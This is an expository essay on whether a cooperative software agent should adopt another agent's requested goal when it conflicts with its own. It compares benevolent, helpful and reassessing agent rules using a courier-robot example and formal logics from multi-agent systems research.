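# Whether a cooperative agent should adopt a requested goal that conflicts with its own

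## What it means to adopt another agent's goal

Goal adoption happens when one agent comes to have a goal because another agent has it or has asked for it. The term comes from the study of multi-agent systems, a part of artificial intelligence that studies how several programs or robots, sometimes along with people, act in a shared environment. Much cooperation depends on goal adoption. A requester asks for something, and a hearer decides whether to take it on as a goal. This decision is hard when there is a goal conflict, meaning that the hearer cannot achieve both the requested goal and a goal it already holds.

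Designers have proposed three rules for an agent that receives a request. A benevolent agent adopts every goal another agent communicates to it. A helpful agent, as the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque used the word in the 1980s, adopts another agent's goal unless that goal conflicts with one it already has. A reassessing agent compares the requested goal with its own, and may then drop its own goal or refuse the request.

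The question arose in the 1980s from work on distributed artificial intelligence, in which programs on networked machines divided up a problem, and on dialogue systems, which conversed with a user. Builders in both fields mostly wrote cooperation into the design. Jeffrey Rosenschein remarked in 1985 that the agents in one such system "help each other because they have been designed that way". Galliers (1989), in *A theoretical framework for computer models of cooperative dialogue, acknowledging multi-agent conflict*, quotes the remark and objects that these systems avoided conflict only because their designers had restricted the setting. Her counterexample borrows Willie, an imaginary household robot from a paper by Cohen and Levesque. Willie is going to the kitchen to fetch a beer for its owner, Fred, when Sally shouts from the bathroom for help. She may be unable to turn off the taps, or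 she may be drowning. Her request conflicts with Willie's goal, and no designer can prevent all such conflicts in a real household.

### The courier and the door

Sally's emergency makes the right answer look obvious, so a more ordinary example from Galliers is better for comparing the rules. An agent is on its way to get something when another agent says "Please open the door", presumably because it wants to walk through. If stopping at the door means the first agent cannot continue its errand, the request conflicts with a goal it already has.

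In a slightly adapted version of the case, courier robot X must deliver a sample by 10:00. On the way, a colleague, Y, asks X to hold a door for five minutes. X knows that doing so would make the delivery late. Y means the request seriously, and X understands it. The case does not specify why Y wants the door held, how much harm a late sample would do, or whether anyone else could hold the door.

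### Beliefs, goals and persistent goals

Explaining what it means for X to adopt Y's goal requires a reasonably exact account of what a goal is. Much of the vocabulary comes from Cohen and Levesque's 1985 conference paper, *Speech Acts and Rationality*. They offer it to describe an agent from the outside, and an agent can fit the description without reasoning in these terms. Galliers, who uses a later version of their logic, adds that she makes no claim about how human minds work.

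In this logic, X believes that the sample is in its tray if the sample is there in every state of the world that X considers possible. The belief may be false. The logic also unrealistically implies that X believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, including those that no machine would have time to work out. Cohen and Levesque accept this as a limitation of the method.

A condition is an agent's goal if it holds in the futures the agent has chosen to pursue. Goals in this sense are narrower than desires. A person can want both to keep a cake and to eat it, or want a Mercedes with no hope of affording one. An agent's goals, however, must be consistent with one another, and an agent does not adopt a goal it believes impossible.

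The demand for consistency explains why a goal conflict forces a choice. Cohen and Levesque derive a small lemma:

$$(\text{GOAL } x\; p) \wedge (\text{BEL } x\; (\text{ALWAYS } (p \supset q))) \supset (\text{GOAL } x\; q)$$

If an agent has the goal that *p*, and believes that *p* brings *q* with it no matter what happens, then *q* is also one of its goals. For example, *p* could be X holding the door for five minutes, and *q* the sample arriving after 10:00. If X adopted the goal of holding the door, the late delivery would also become a goal, though only in the sense that it is part of the future X has chosen. But X already has the goal of delivering on time, so it cannot adopt the goal of holding the door while keeping that one.

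How easily something can go depends on the agent's commitment. Cohen and Levesque define a persistent goal as one that the agent keeps until it meets one of two conditions:

$$(\text{P-GOAL } x\; p) = (\text{GOAL } x\; p) \wedge [\text{PREREQ } x\; ((\text{BEL } x\; p) \vee (\text{BEL } x\; (\text{ALWAYS } x\; \neg p)))\; \neg(\text{GOAL } x\; p)]$$

The part in square brackets means that the agent cannot drop the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will stay false whatever the agent does. If one plan fails, the agent looks for another. Galliers reports that later versions of the theory tie the goal to a reason and let the agent drop the goal when that reason no longer applies. So Willie may stop trying to fetch the beer once Fred has it, if there is none in the fridge, or if Fred is no longer thirsty. In the abstract of *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen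 and Levesque equate specifying when an agent can drop its goals with specifying how it is committed to them.

X's delivery is a persistent goal. X may abandon it only after handing over the sample, concluding that it cannot arrive by 10:00, or learning that nobody needs the sample any more. A colleague's request for something else is not one of these grounds. Galliers thought the grounds were too narrow and added the agent's own preference.

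By definition, an agent adopts a goal only if it takes on the goal because another agent has it. Galliers retells an example from Richard Power's work on conversation, in which two art enthusiasts arrive separately at a gallery, each meaning to destroy the same shocking picture. A guard stops one of them, and the other tears the canvas. This achieves the goal for both, but neither adopted it from the other. The later formalism captures this by making an adopted goal depend on the requester still having it. If Y no longer wants the door held, a hearer that was holding it for Y's sake is free to stop.

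### What a request does

A request is an attempt to change the hearer's mind. The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in 1962 that speaking is a kind of action, and he separated the act performed in saying something, such as requesting or warning, from its effect on the hearer. John Searle later listed conditions for each kind of act. For a request, the speaker must want the thing done and must intend the utterance to count as an attempt to get the hearer to do it. The hearer must be able to do it, and it must not be obvious that the hearer would do it anyway. Because an attempt can fail, Y has made a complete request whether or not X stops at the door.

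In *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, Cohen and Perrault (1979) treated requesting and informing as operators, which planning programs used to represent physical actions. Each operator has preconditions that must hold before the action and effects that hold afterwards. A machine could then put "move to the door" and "ask Tom to open the door" in the same plan. Moving changes the machine's location, while asking mainly changes the models that speaker and hearer keep of each other's beliefs and goals.

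Their scheme also contained a separate act called "cause-to-want". As Galliers describes it, a request makes the hearer believe that the speaker has a certain goal, and cause-to-want takes the hearer from that belief to having the goal. The second step followed automatically from the first. This was a reasonable shortcut, since Cohen and Perrault had limited themselves to conversations in which the parties typically cooperate on a task, such as buying something, but it hides the hearer's decision about whether to adopt the goal.

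### Understanding a request without adopting its goal

The gap between the two steps is clear in the main proof of *Speech Acts and Rationality*, which starts with an imperative and ends with the hearer doing the requested action. In the courier example, Y says "hold the door" while X is paying attention. X takes it as common ground that Y wants X to think that Y wants X to form a persistent goal of holding the door. The proof begins with what Y wants X to think because speakers do not always mean what they say. If X also takes it as common ground that Y is sincere, it follows that Y does want X to form the goal. X is competent to hold doors, and holding this one is not forever impossible, so X concludes that Y wants X to end up holding it.

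Up to this point the hearer has only learned something about the speaker. In the next line of the proof, the hearer forms a persistent goal of its own. For that step Cohen and Levesque need a premise that none of the earlier lines depend on, that the hearer is helpful towards the speaker. Their summary of what a request is, also drawn from the proof, stops before this premise comes in. It describes the effect of a request as a belief about what the speaker wants, which the hearer takes the speaker to share. On their analysis, then, a request is complete once the hearer understands it, and adopting the goal requires a further principle about what kind of agent the hearer is. The three rules are rival candidates for that principle.

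An imperative does not always express a goal that the speaker has. If someone says "go jump in the lake" when everybody knows that the lake is freezing, the hearer can work out that the speaker doesn't want them to do it, so there is no goal to adopt or refuse. Cohen and Levesque (1988), in *Rational Interaction As The Basis For Communication*, likewise separate insincere and nonserious imperatives from true requests. A hearer that ignores the lake remark has interpreted it correctly. Only the case where a hearer understands a serious request and declines it bears on the choice between the rules.

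Galliers gives the example of A asking B to make a cup of tea. Both now believe that A wants tea, but B may or may not make it. Her logic includes the general assumption that an agent that recognises another's goal for it believes that it will eventually either do the requested action or not do it. This adds nothing formally, since agents in her logic already believe this about every action. But it expresses her view that recognising a goal isn't enough to determine whether an agent adopts it, and that the conditions for adoption must come from something other than recognition.

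Later software handles the gap in different ways. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) covers *speech-act* messages, which a program labels as requests or assertions, and gives an example in an agent programming language. The receiving agent has two plans for an incoming goal. Under one, it tells the requester that it has adopted the goal, tries to achieve it, and reports back when it believes it has succeeded. Under the other, it replies that it will not adopt the goal. The language has no built-in rule for choosing between the plans, so the programmer specifies the circumstances that trigger each one.

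*Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) gives each agent a ranked list of goals. A request inserts the new goal at the top and pushes every other goal down one place. According to a footnote, this is for simplicity, and one could as easily model an agent that accepts goals only from a trusted source, only when they fit its core goals, and only at a rank just below those. The difference is large, because in the first version any stranger can displace the agent's most important task.

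### Conflicts that talking removes, and conflicts that remain

Some conflicts turn out to be misunderstandings. In *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning*, Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019) sort conflicts between self-driving cars by what it takes to resolve them. They define two agents with complete information as being in conflict if each could accomplish all its goals if the other did as it asked, but no course of action accomplishes the goals of both. Real cars have incomplete information, so a car may believe it is in a conflict when it is not.

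Their example is set on a two-lane highway. Car A is approaching an obstacle and wants to change lanes, while car B is coming up from behind in the other lane. A is willing to pull in behind B if B is fast, but would rather go first if B is slow. A's sensors disagree about B's speed: its radar indicates that B is fast, and its lidar, a laser sensor, indicates that B is slow. B reports that it is fast, and A resolves the conflict by trusting that report over its own sensors. In a variant, A knows that B is fast now but worries that B may brake. B can resolve this by disclosing that it plans not to slow down.

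If B will not disclose its plan, A can still disclose its own goal that B stay fast and ask B to respect it. When B agrees to adopt that goal, there is no goal conflict in the sense used here, because all of both cars' goals remain achievable. The drawback, according to Damm and colleagues, is that the agents have to reveal information. A benevolent hearer and a helpful one would behave the same way in B's position.

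In the last variant, A wants to change lane immediately and drive fast, but B also wants to drive fast, which rules out A's immediate lane change. More information cannot make all these goals achievable together. The cars have to agree on which goals to sacrifice, so they assign a value to each achievable combination of goals and choose the one with the highest value. Both cars value avoiding a collision most. B's goal of driving fast takes priority because B is in the fast lane, and A gives up its remaining goals.

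The courier's problem is of this last kind. X can explain about the sample and Y can explain about the door, but spending five minutes at the door will still make the delivery late. The problem differs from the highway case because the two cars negotiate a joint answer, while X has received a request and must decide what to do with its own goal. The highway method would also need numerical values that nobody has supplied for the courier. Damm and colleagues assume a function that assigns these values, and note that it would have to reflect morals, ethics and the law.

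## The case for adopting every goal that is communicated

The simplest thing for courier X to do is hold the door because Y asked, as a benevolent agent would. Galliers observes that early builders mostly left this rule of compliance implicit because they were focused on other problems. They wanted programs that could divide up work or plan sentences, and a hearer that always complied let them concentrate on that.

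### How early systems built the rule in

Richard Power's 1979 program has two parts, John and Mary, which converse to agree on plans. John announces a goal and asks Mary to cooperate, then asks for help in making a plan. Mary agrees to both requests. Their representations of the plan are always identical, so announcing a goal is enough to make it Mary's goal too.

The contract net, which Davis and Smith described in 1983, works more like competitive tendering. A program that receives a task divides it into subtasks and offers them to other programs on the network. Those programs bid for the subtasks, and the first program examines the bids and assigns the work. The bidding settles only which program does what, not whether a hearer will help. As Galliers points out, the programs agree completely on the goals and how to divide them. A hearer that is awarded a subtask gains a new subgoal of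 a goal it already has.

Cohen and Perrault made the step explicit in their act CAUSE-TO-WANT. With AGT1 as the requester, AGT as the hearer and ACT as the requested action, its precondition and effect are:

$$\text{Precondition: AGT BELIEVE (AGT1 BELIEVE (AGT1 WANT ACT))}$$

$$\text{Effect: AGT BELIEVE (AGT WANT ACT)}$$

In the courier example, once X believes that Y wants the door held, X wants to hold it. A revised version adds that the hearer must believe it can do the action, but neither version mentions the hearer's other goals. Cohen and Perrault acknowledged that their analysis "trivializes the process it is intended to model".

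Douglas Appelt's KAMP, from the early 1980s, planned English sentences as part of a larger plan to get another agent's help with a physical task. It was built on the assumption that a hearer who is disposed to help someone adopts that person's goal once it knows what the person intends to bring about, however it found out.

Stanley Rosenschein gave the broadest version in *Abstract theories of discourse and the formal specification of programs that converse* (1981). He is not the Jeffrey Rosenschein who later criticised such systems. He defined one agent as cooperative towards another at a particular time if it adopts whatever goals it perceives the other to have. X would then hold the door if it merely noticed Y struggling. But because the definition applies to particular agents at particular times, X could be cooperative towards hospital staff and not towards visitors, or only during its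 shift.

### Why a designer would choose it

If X belongs to the same hospital as Y, the robot or person at the door, X has no separate interests to protect. The time X spends helping and the time Y saves both belong to the hospital. Builders of distributed systems also hoped that agents working together would finish sooner, or do things that none could do alone. Mohamed and Huhns report in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm* that even d'Inverno, Luck and Wooldridge, who reject benevolence for most multi-agent settings, consider it reasonable for many systems that solve a problem jointly.

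Compliance also makes planning much easier for the requester. In an example from Cohen and Perrault, a system needs to find out where a key is. Tom knows, but the system can talk only to John, so it plans to ask John to ask Tom to tell the system. John is "an intermediary who is just expected to do what he is asked". The same method can produce a plan with any number of intermediaries. If each of them might refuse, the planner would need to know something about each one's other goals, or have a fallback. If five hearers in a chain each complied nine times out of ten, independently, the plan would succeed only about 59% of the time.

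Adopting every requested goal also avoids the need to bargain. In one of Galliers's scenarios, Fred asks his robot, Willie, for a beer while Willie is ironing, and Willie replies that Fred will then have to iron his own shirt. Galliers values this kind of exchange because it can lead to an agreement. A benevolent robot would just fetch the beer, which is quicker, and better for an owner who has already decided that he wants a beer more than an ironed shirt.

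Appelt gave the most direct defence of the assumption. He granted that people seldom want everything they know someone else wants, but wrote that where a conversation is restricted to a cooperative task, the assumption "will suffice to produce reasonable behaviour". Allen and Perrault's program for answering questions about train times is an example. When a passenger asks when the Montreal train leaves, the program infers that the passenger wants to board it, adopts that goal, and gives the gate as well as the time. An enquiry clerk has no goal that competes with this one, so adopting it does no harm. Appelt's claim is hard to fault because it covers only agents whose task keeps conflicts away, which excludes a courier who gets an unexpected request in a corridor.

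Designers can still get a good deal of compliance by asking for it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured how often language-model agents with tasks of their own did favours for another agent. The favour rate was 86% when they had 15 turns to finish a task, 43% with eight turns and zero with four, although the agents still succeeded at 98% of their own tasks. An explicit instruction to help when possible raised the four-turn rate to 87%, so the agents had evidently been able to help without it. But they volunteered 93% of those favours, and the other agent asked directly in only 7% of tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence of agents' readiness to help than of how they respond to a request that would make their own task fail.

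### Two meanings of benevolence

Researchers use "benevolence" in two ways, and arguments about the rule often confuse the two. Jennings and Campos, whom Mohamed and Huhns cite, describe benevolent agents as accepting all requests and carrying out every goal they are capable of, first come, first served. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) instead defines benevolence as the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals, and adds that modern definitions of an agent tend to omit this assumption.

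An agent can accept requests without having compatible goals, and vice versa, because accepting is something the agent does, while compatibility is a fact about the agents' situation. If X had nothing to deliver, its goals would be compatible with Y's, but it could still ignore the request and roll past. X could also accept every request while its goals directly conflicted with Y's.

Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) wrote in *Deals Among Rational Agents* that nearly all researchers in distributed artificial intelligence assumed their agents had identical or non-conflicting goals, and so had the agents carry out whatever tasks others requested. They called this the "benevolent agent assumption". Accepting every request is safe only when the goals are compatible. A hearer that does so adds every goal requested of it to the goals it is still pursuing, and it can achieve them all only if none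 rules out another.

This condition is demanding because the requests must be compatible with the hearer's existing goals and with one another. Even a robot with no goals of its own will fail if two people ask it for incompatible things. Sharing an overall aim is not enough either. Rosenschein and Genesereth imagine robots building a space station together. They share the goal of finishing it, but their separate tasks can conflict when fuel runs low or an object drifts out of place. A single owner can give its robots the same purpose but cannot foresee every such event.

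### What the courier has to drop

The courier example does not meet the condition, because adding the goal about the door would make X's goals inconsistent. "Adopt every goal that is communicated" is therefore an incomplete instruction, and the designer has to specify which goal X should drop.

CAUSE-TO-WANT has no such clause. Cohen and Perrault described the effects of an act by listing what to add to the planner's model of the world, and in a footnote they set aside the question of what to delete. CAUSE-TO-WANT therefore gives the hearer a new want without removing any old ones. This is harmless in a conversation about train times, but it doesn't specify what X should do.

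Under one possible clause, the agent keeps its older goal. X would then decline to hold the door, which would make it a helpful agent rather than a benevolent one. Mohamed and Huhns, who defend benevolence as a social norm, make a similar exception. Their benevolent driver stops to drag a mattress off the road for other drivers, but not if a passenger is having a heart attack.

Another option is a queue, as in the first-come, first-served version. X would accept Y's request, deliver the sample, and then come back to the door. That would be sensible if Y wanted a cupboard tidied, but Y needs the door held now, so accepting the request and queuing it has the same effect as refusing it.

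The clause closest to the rule's intent is that the latest request takes priority, so X drops the delivery and holds the door. The delivery can then no longer be a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense. A designer could avoid this problem by having X hold each goal only until someone asks for something incompatible, but then anyone could end X's commitment to the delivery by making such a request. And if a dispatcher had asked for the delivery, X would be dropping one communicated goal to adopt another.

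### When the latest request wins

Suppose Willie, the household robot, is midway between the kitchen and the bathroom, 30 seconds from each. Sally calls for help from the bathroom, and Willie sets off towards her. After 20 seconds Fred repeats his order for a beer, so Willie turns round and heads for the kitchen. Twenty seconds later, Willie is back where it started and Sally calls again. If the two keep alternating like this, Willie never gets closer than ten seconds from the bathroom and never reaches the kitchen. If only one of them had been asking, Willie would have reached the right room in 30 seconds.

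The repeated orders are realistic. In Galliers's version of the story, Fred catches Willie on the way to the bathroom and angrily asks why it is disobeying. Under her proposal, Willie can explain what has happened to Sally, and Fred may change his mind. If Willie instead always adopts the latest request, Fred's complaint makes it reverse course again. Willie obeys whoever spoke last, even though Sally may be drowning, so she and Fred each have a reason to keep shouting.

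Keeping the displaced goal on a list doesn't solve this problem. The program described earlier puts each new request at the top of a ranked list, so the older goal moves down one place and the agent can return to it once the newer one is done. But if two people alternate requests, the top two goals keep changing places. The designer could make Willie finish whatever it has started, or ignore repeated requests for a while. Either change would stop the robot from going back and forth, but for some period it wouldn't act on what people ask.

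A lottery could also settle the matter once. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* describes two agents that want the same block in different places. They share the work that serves both goals, doing 2 units each, and then toss a coin to decide whose goal to satisfy. Each has an even chance if both are honest, but one can raise its chance to 4/7 by misdescribing its goal. A robot that tossed a coin between Fred and Sally would reach one destination, provided it then ignored further requests from the loser. But it would be choosing without regard to whether the request was about a beer or a possible drowning.

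### Agents with different owners

Rosenschein and Genesereth's main objection was that agents in the real world have their own goals and will not necessarily help one another. One of their examples is an automated secretary that arranges a meeting with another person's secretary. It has to represent its owner's wishes, and it would be no use to its owner if it accepted every time the other side proposed. They also mention autonomous vehicles from two allied armies, which should cooperate to some extent but may have different missions.

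Their alternative is for the agents to make deals. Each agent lists the joint outcomes it is willing to accept, and an outcome on everyone's list becomes a binding deal. If several outcomes qualify, a fair arbiter chooses among them. If none does, each agent makes its own move. One of their examples has these payoffs, with the first agent's before the slash:

| | Second agent chooses A | Second agent chooses B |
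|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses A | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| First agent chooses B | 2 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

In this scheme, a benevolent first agent would list every outcome, leaving the choice to the second agent. The second agent would list only its favourite, which gives the first agent 2 and itself 5. Without a deal, the first agent does better by choosing A whatever the other does. If the second agent expects this, it will choose B, and they get 2 each. The first agent therefore gets 2 either way, but its benevolence raises the total from 4 to 7. A company that owned both agents would want the first one to be benevolent. If the agents have separate owners, the first agent has no reason of its own to agree, since all the gain goes to the other side.

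The result depends on the payoffs. If the outcome worth 2 and 5 were worth 0 and 3 instead, the second agent would still ask for it and a benevolent partner would still agree. The total would then be 3, less than the 4 they would get with no deal. So even a single owner of both agents can lose from unconditional compliance when requesters consider only their own payoffs.

Durfee, Lesser and Corkill, who built systems of the kind being criticized, replied in 1987 that agents with shared goals need no benevolence. They argued that if the agents communicate well enough, each knows what the others are doing and can see that cooperation is in its own interest. Galliers thought this still assumed benevolence, since the agents always cooperate. Her description of the systems is fair, but Durfee, Lesser and Corkill also gave up the rule that an agent should adopt every goal communicated to it, because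 an agent that helps in order to serve a shared goal has a reason to refuse a request that would damage that goal.

Defenders have a stronger case if they limit whose requests the agent must accept. *Autonomous Agents Coordination* (2011) describes a programming language in which an agent can declare that it serves requests from a list of named agents or from "all", and can attach a condition about the current state of the world. A hospital could have its couriers obey only its own staff, which largely answers the objection about different owners. This restriction would not help X if Y were on the staff. The hospital could add the condition that X is not carrying an urgent sample, but its programmers would then have to resolve each such conflict in advance.

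A designer can also keep conflicting requests from reaching the hearer. Michael Georgeff's 1983 work on coordinating robots used a supervisor process to prevent conflicts between their plans. If a dispatcher checked every request before passing it on, X could safely accept whatever arrived, because the dispatcher would already have chosen between the sample and the door. But Galliers's objection to restricted settings applies here too, since Y speaks to X directly in the corridor.

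## The case for adopting a goal unless it conflicts with one already held

X, a helpful courier, would hold the door for Y if it had time. It does not, so it continues its delivery without helping.

### Cohen and Levesque's definition

Cohen and Levesque first put this rule into symbols in 1985 and later revised it. In the revised version, which Galliers quotes, x is the hearer, y is the requester and a is any act:

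$$(\text{HELPFUL } x\; y) = \forall a\; [(\text{BEL } x\; (\text{GOAL } y\; \Diamond(\text{DONE } x\; a))) \wedge \neg(\text{GOAL } x\; \Box\neg(\text{DONE } x\; a))$$
$$\supset (\text{P-R-GOAL } x\; (\text{DONE } x\; a)\; (\text{GOAL } y\; \Diamond(\text{DONE } x\; a)))]$$

The diamond means "eventually" and the box means "always". A P-R-GOAL is a persistent goal that can lapse when the reason for it does. So x is helpful towards y if x forms a persistent goal of doing anything it believes y wants it to do, unless x has the goal of never doing it. The reason for the new goal is that y wants the thing done. The 1985 version had no such reason, so if Y changed their mind after one minute, X would have had to keep holding the door for the other four.

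Under the definition, a request conflicts with X's goals if X already has the goal of never doing the requested act. X can have that goal without having been told not to hold doors. X has the goal of delivering by 10:00, and it believes that, whatever else happens, it can't deliver on time if it holds this door for five minutes. By the lemma about consequences, X therefore already has the goal of not holding the door, so the definition doesn't require it to help.

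For this to work, the description of the act has to specify when it happens. If Y's request were just "hold a door for five minutes", X could deliver the sample and then hold some door for five minutes, which would be no use to Y.

The definition is also weaker than the usual paraphrase, "adopts a goal unless it conflicts". It requires a helpful agent to adopt a goal in some cases and leaves the others open, so a benevolent agent, which adopts the goal in every case, also satisfies it. X cannot hold the door because its goals must be consistent and the delivery is a persistent goal. If the delivery were an ordinary goal, X could give it up for Y and still count as helpful.

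Cohen and Levesque also revised their account of requests. In the later definition, as Galliers sets it out, a request is a committed attempt to make it common ground that the requester wants an act done, and to get the hearer to form a persistent goal of doing it that lasts only while the requester still wants it done. The requester also hopes that the hearer will be helpful, keep the goal until achieving it, and so eventually do the act.

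On this definition, a requester who fails will try again. But repeating the same words to a helpful agent with the same goals won't help Y succeed.

### How a request changes what an agent wants

HELPFUL specifies which goals an agent should have, but not how to get from its old goals to the new ones. *Goal Change* (Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, 2005) provides a procedure for this. It uses the situation calculus, a logic in which each situation results from a sequence of actions and possible futures branch out from it. Its agents adopt a requested goal if they have no conflicting one, then keep it until the requesting agent cancels the request.

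Two relations describe the agent's state of mind. K picks out every situation the agent thinks it might be in now. W picks out every situation in which all that the agent wants has come true, however far in the future. W takes no account of what the agent knows, so the authors combine it with K. They consider only paths that start from a situation s″ that the agent thinks it might be in and end in a wanted situation s′. The agent has ψ as a goal if ψ holds on all of these paths:

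$$\text{Goal}(agt, \psi, s) = \forall s', s''.\; W(agt, s', s) \wedge K(agt, s'', s) \wedge s'' \preceq s' \supset \psi[s'', s']$$

An action a can change what the agent wants in two ways:

$$W(agt, s', do(a,s)) \equiv W^{+}(agt,a,s',s) \vee (W(agt,s',s) \wedge \neg W^{-}(agt,a,s',s))$$

After the action, the agent wants s′ if the action has restored it, or if the agent wanted it before and the action hasn't removed it. Requests do the removing:

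$$W^{-}(agt,a,s',s) = \exists requester, \psi, s''.\; a = \text{REQUEST}(requester, agt, \psi) \wedge \neg\text{Goal}(agt, \neg\psi, s)$$
$$\wedge\; K(agt,s'',s) \wedge s'' \preceq s' \wedge \neg\psi[do(a,s''), s']$$

A request for ψ thus removes every future in which ψ fails, provided that the agent doesn't already have the goal ¬ψ. That proviso is the conflict test. Theorem 4.1 in the paper follows almost at once:

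$$\neg\text{Goal}(agt,\neg\psi,s) \supset \text{Goal}(agt,\psi,do(\text{REQUEST}(requester,agt,\psi),s))$$

If the agent has no conflicting goal, a request for ψ removes the paths where ψ is false from the set it wants. The agent then has the goal ψ, because ψ holds on every path that remains. Checking for a conflict first ensures that some path remains. If an agent that wanted ¬ψ accepted the request, it would remove every path it wanted. Anything is trivially true of every path in an empty set, so the agent would have every goal at once, and its goals would not help it choose what to do.

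### The courier in the 2005 system

Suppose that X starts its shift with no goals, a dispatcher asks it to deliver the sample by 10:00, and Y then asks it to hold the door. X knows that three kinds of future are possible: it delivers on time but doesn't hold the door, it holds the door but doesn't deliver on time, or it does neither.

| Event | Futures X wants afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start of the shift | All three |
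| The dispatcher asks for delivery by 10:00 | On time, door not held |
| Y asks X to hold the door | On time, door not held |
| The dispatcher cancels the delivery | All three |
| Y asks again | Not on time, door held |

When the dispatcher asks, X has no goal against delivering, so the theorem applies and eliminates the two kinds of future without an on-time delivery. In the only kind left, X doesn't hold the door for anyone. X therefore has the goal of not holding it, so Y's request fails the conflict test and X's goals stay the same.

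*Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2020) borrows a model from family therapy that helps to classify this rule. One friend would like to play cards or watch a film, and another suggests a film or tea in the garden. An option may appeal to both friends, only the first, only the second, or neither. The first friend may end up wanting or not wanting the options in each of these four groups, so there are sixteen possible ways to respond. A "sharer" keeps only what both want, which is the film. A "maintainer" sticks to cards or a film, and an "acceptor" switches to a film or tea. In these terms, a robot that always obeys the latest request is an acceptor, while the 2005 agent is a sharer when the request overlaps with what it already wants and a maintainer when there is no overlap.

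The conflict test detects only conflicts that the agent is certain of. Suppose X thinks the lift might be waiting, in which case it could hold the door and still be on time. Then at least one path X wants includes both holding the door and being on time, so X does not have the goal of not holding the door and must accept the request. The system has no probabilities, so a 1% chance that the lift is there counts the same as a 99% chance. After accepting, X wants only the paths in which it does both. If the lift turns out to be upstairs and there is no time for both, X has no wanted path left.

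The same thing happens whenever a goal becomes unachievable. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* (Shapiro and Brewka, 2007) points out that the 2005 agent keeps a goal even when it believes the goal is impossible. Under the axioms, this not only wastes effort but also makes the agent reject new requests. If it is 10:05 and X still has the sample, no path from here contains an on-time delivery. X then trivially has every goal, including the goal of not holding the door, so Y's request to hold it fails the conflict test. In Shapiro and Brewka's version, the agent drops a goal it believes impossible, and may take the goal up again if it later decides that belief was mistaken.

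### The first request wins

If two requests conflict, the 2005 agent adopts the goal of whichever arrives first. Had Y spoken before the dispatcher, X would have adopted the goal of holding the door, and the request for an on-time delivery would have failed the test. The axiom for removing futures includes a variable for the requester, but its result does not depend on who that is, and it does not represent the goal's importance. Under HELPFUL, the first request also prevails if its goal is persistent.

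This stops Willie from going back and forth. If Sally calls from the bathroom before Fred orders his beer, Willie goes to Sally, even if Fred keeps repeating his order. But if Fred orders first, Willie fetches the beer even though Sally may be drowning. Shapiro and colleagues describe their test as a simple way of handling conflicts and suggest that a request from the agent's owner might displace an earlier one from someone else.

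### A refused request stays refused

The dispatcher can call off the delivery with a second kind of message, CANCELREQUEST. It works only for the agent that made the original request, and it brings back futures as follows:

$$W^{+}(agt,a,s',s) = \exists s_i, a_1.\; W(agt,s',s_i) \wedge do(a_1,s_i) \preceq s \wedge \text{CANCELS}(agt,a,a_1)$$
$$\wedge\; \forall a^{*},s^{*}.\,[do(a_1,s_i) \prec do(a^{*},s^{*}) \preceq s \supset \neg W^{-}(agt,a^{*},s',s^{*})]$$

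Here a₁ is the original request and sᵢ is the situation just before it. The agent wants a future again if it wanted that future in sᵢ and no later request has removed it.

At the start of the shift, X wanted all three kinds of future. The only request since the dispatcher's came from Y, and it ruled out no futures because it failed the conflict test. So X wants all three again. X holds the door in only one of the three, so holding the door is not a goal. X is free to help Y but has no goal of doing so. If Y asks again, X will agree because the conflict is gone.

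Shapiro and colleagues say that after a cancellation, the agent wants what it would have wanted "if the corresponding REQUEST action had never happened". Read literally, this would revive Y's request, because X would have agreed to hold the door if not for the delivery. But their formula tests Y's request against the goals X actually had when Y made it, so it would not revive the request.

HELPFUL has the opposite result because it depends on what X believes Y wants now, not on a request. If X drops the delivery while it still believes that Y wants the door held, the conflict ends, and a helpful X must adopt the goal without another request. This requires X to remember Y and keep its belief about what Y wants up to date. The 2005 agent doesn't need this memory, but Y has to find out that X has become free.

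That can take a lot of work, as the paper's own application, a meeting scheduler, shows. An organising program asks each participant's personal agent to adopt the goal that its owner attend at a certain time. The personal agent agrees unless it has already scheduled a conflicting meeting, and reports its answer. If anyone declines, the organiser cancels the meeting with everyone.

Suppose two organisers want Ann at the same hour on Tuesday, one for a budget meeting and one for a hiring meeting. The budget organiser asks first and Ann's agent accepts. It then declines the hiring meeting, and the hiring organiser cancels it. An hour later Bob declines the budget meeting, so that is cancelled too. Ann is now free and everyone could attend the hiring meeting, but it won't happen unless its organiser tries again.

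Shapiro and Brewka's agent keeps a record of the requests it has passed over and chooses a consistent set by priority, so it can later adopt a request like Y's. Even this agent wouldn't adopt the request for the hiring meeting, because the organiser has withdrawn it.

Cancellation in the 2005 system can also fail when two requests are compatible. Say the dispatcher asks X to deliver a sample, and the pharmacy then asks it to collect a box. Later the dispatcher cancels, which leaves X wanting the futures in which it collects the box. When the pharmacy cancels too, X gets back the futures it wanted just before the pharmacy's request. X delivers the sample in all of those futures, because the delivery had not yet been cancelled at that time. X never gets back the futures in which it does neither job, so it is left with the goal of doing at least one of two things that nobody wants any more.

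The theorem about successful cancellation doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that no other request or cancellation came in between. The paper says that this part of the system needs more work. The fault is in the bookkeeping, so a designer could keep the conflict test and repair the rest.

### The value of a settled goal

The best argument for the helpful rule is that an agent can only think about so much. *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack, 1988) describes an agent with limited time and computing power. A major function of its plans is to reduce how much further reasoning it has to do. Once X has decided to deliver the sample, it can choose a route and ignore options that don't fit the plan. If it reconsidered the delivery whenever somebody spoke to it, having a plan would save it little reasoning.

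Suppose X meets ten people on its way and needs 30 seconds per person to find out why they want help and compare that with the delivery. The comparisons would take five minutes, as long as holding the door, and X would be late without having helped anyone. Checking for a conflict also takes time, since X has to work out how the request would affect its schedule. But X can do that without knowing why Y wants the door held or how much harm a late sample would cause.

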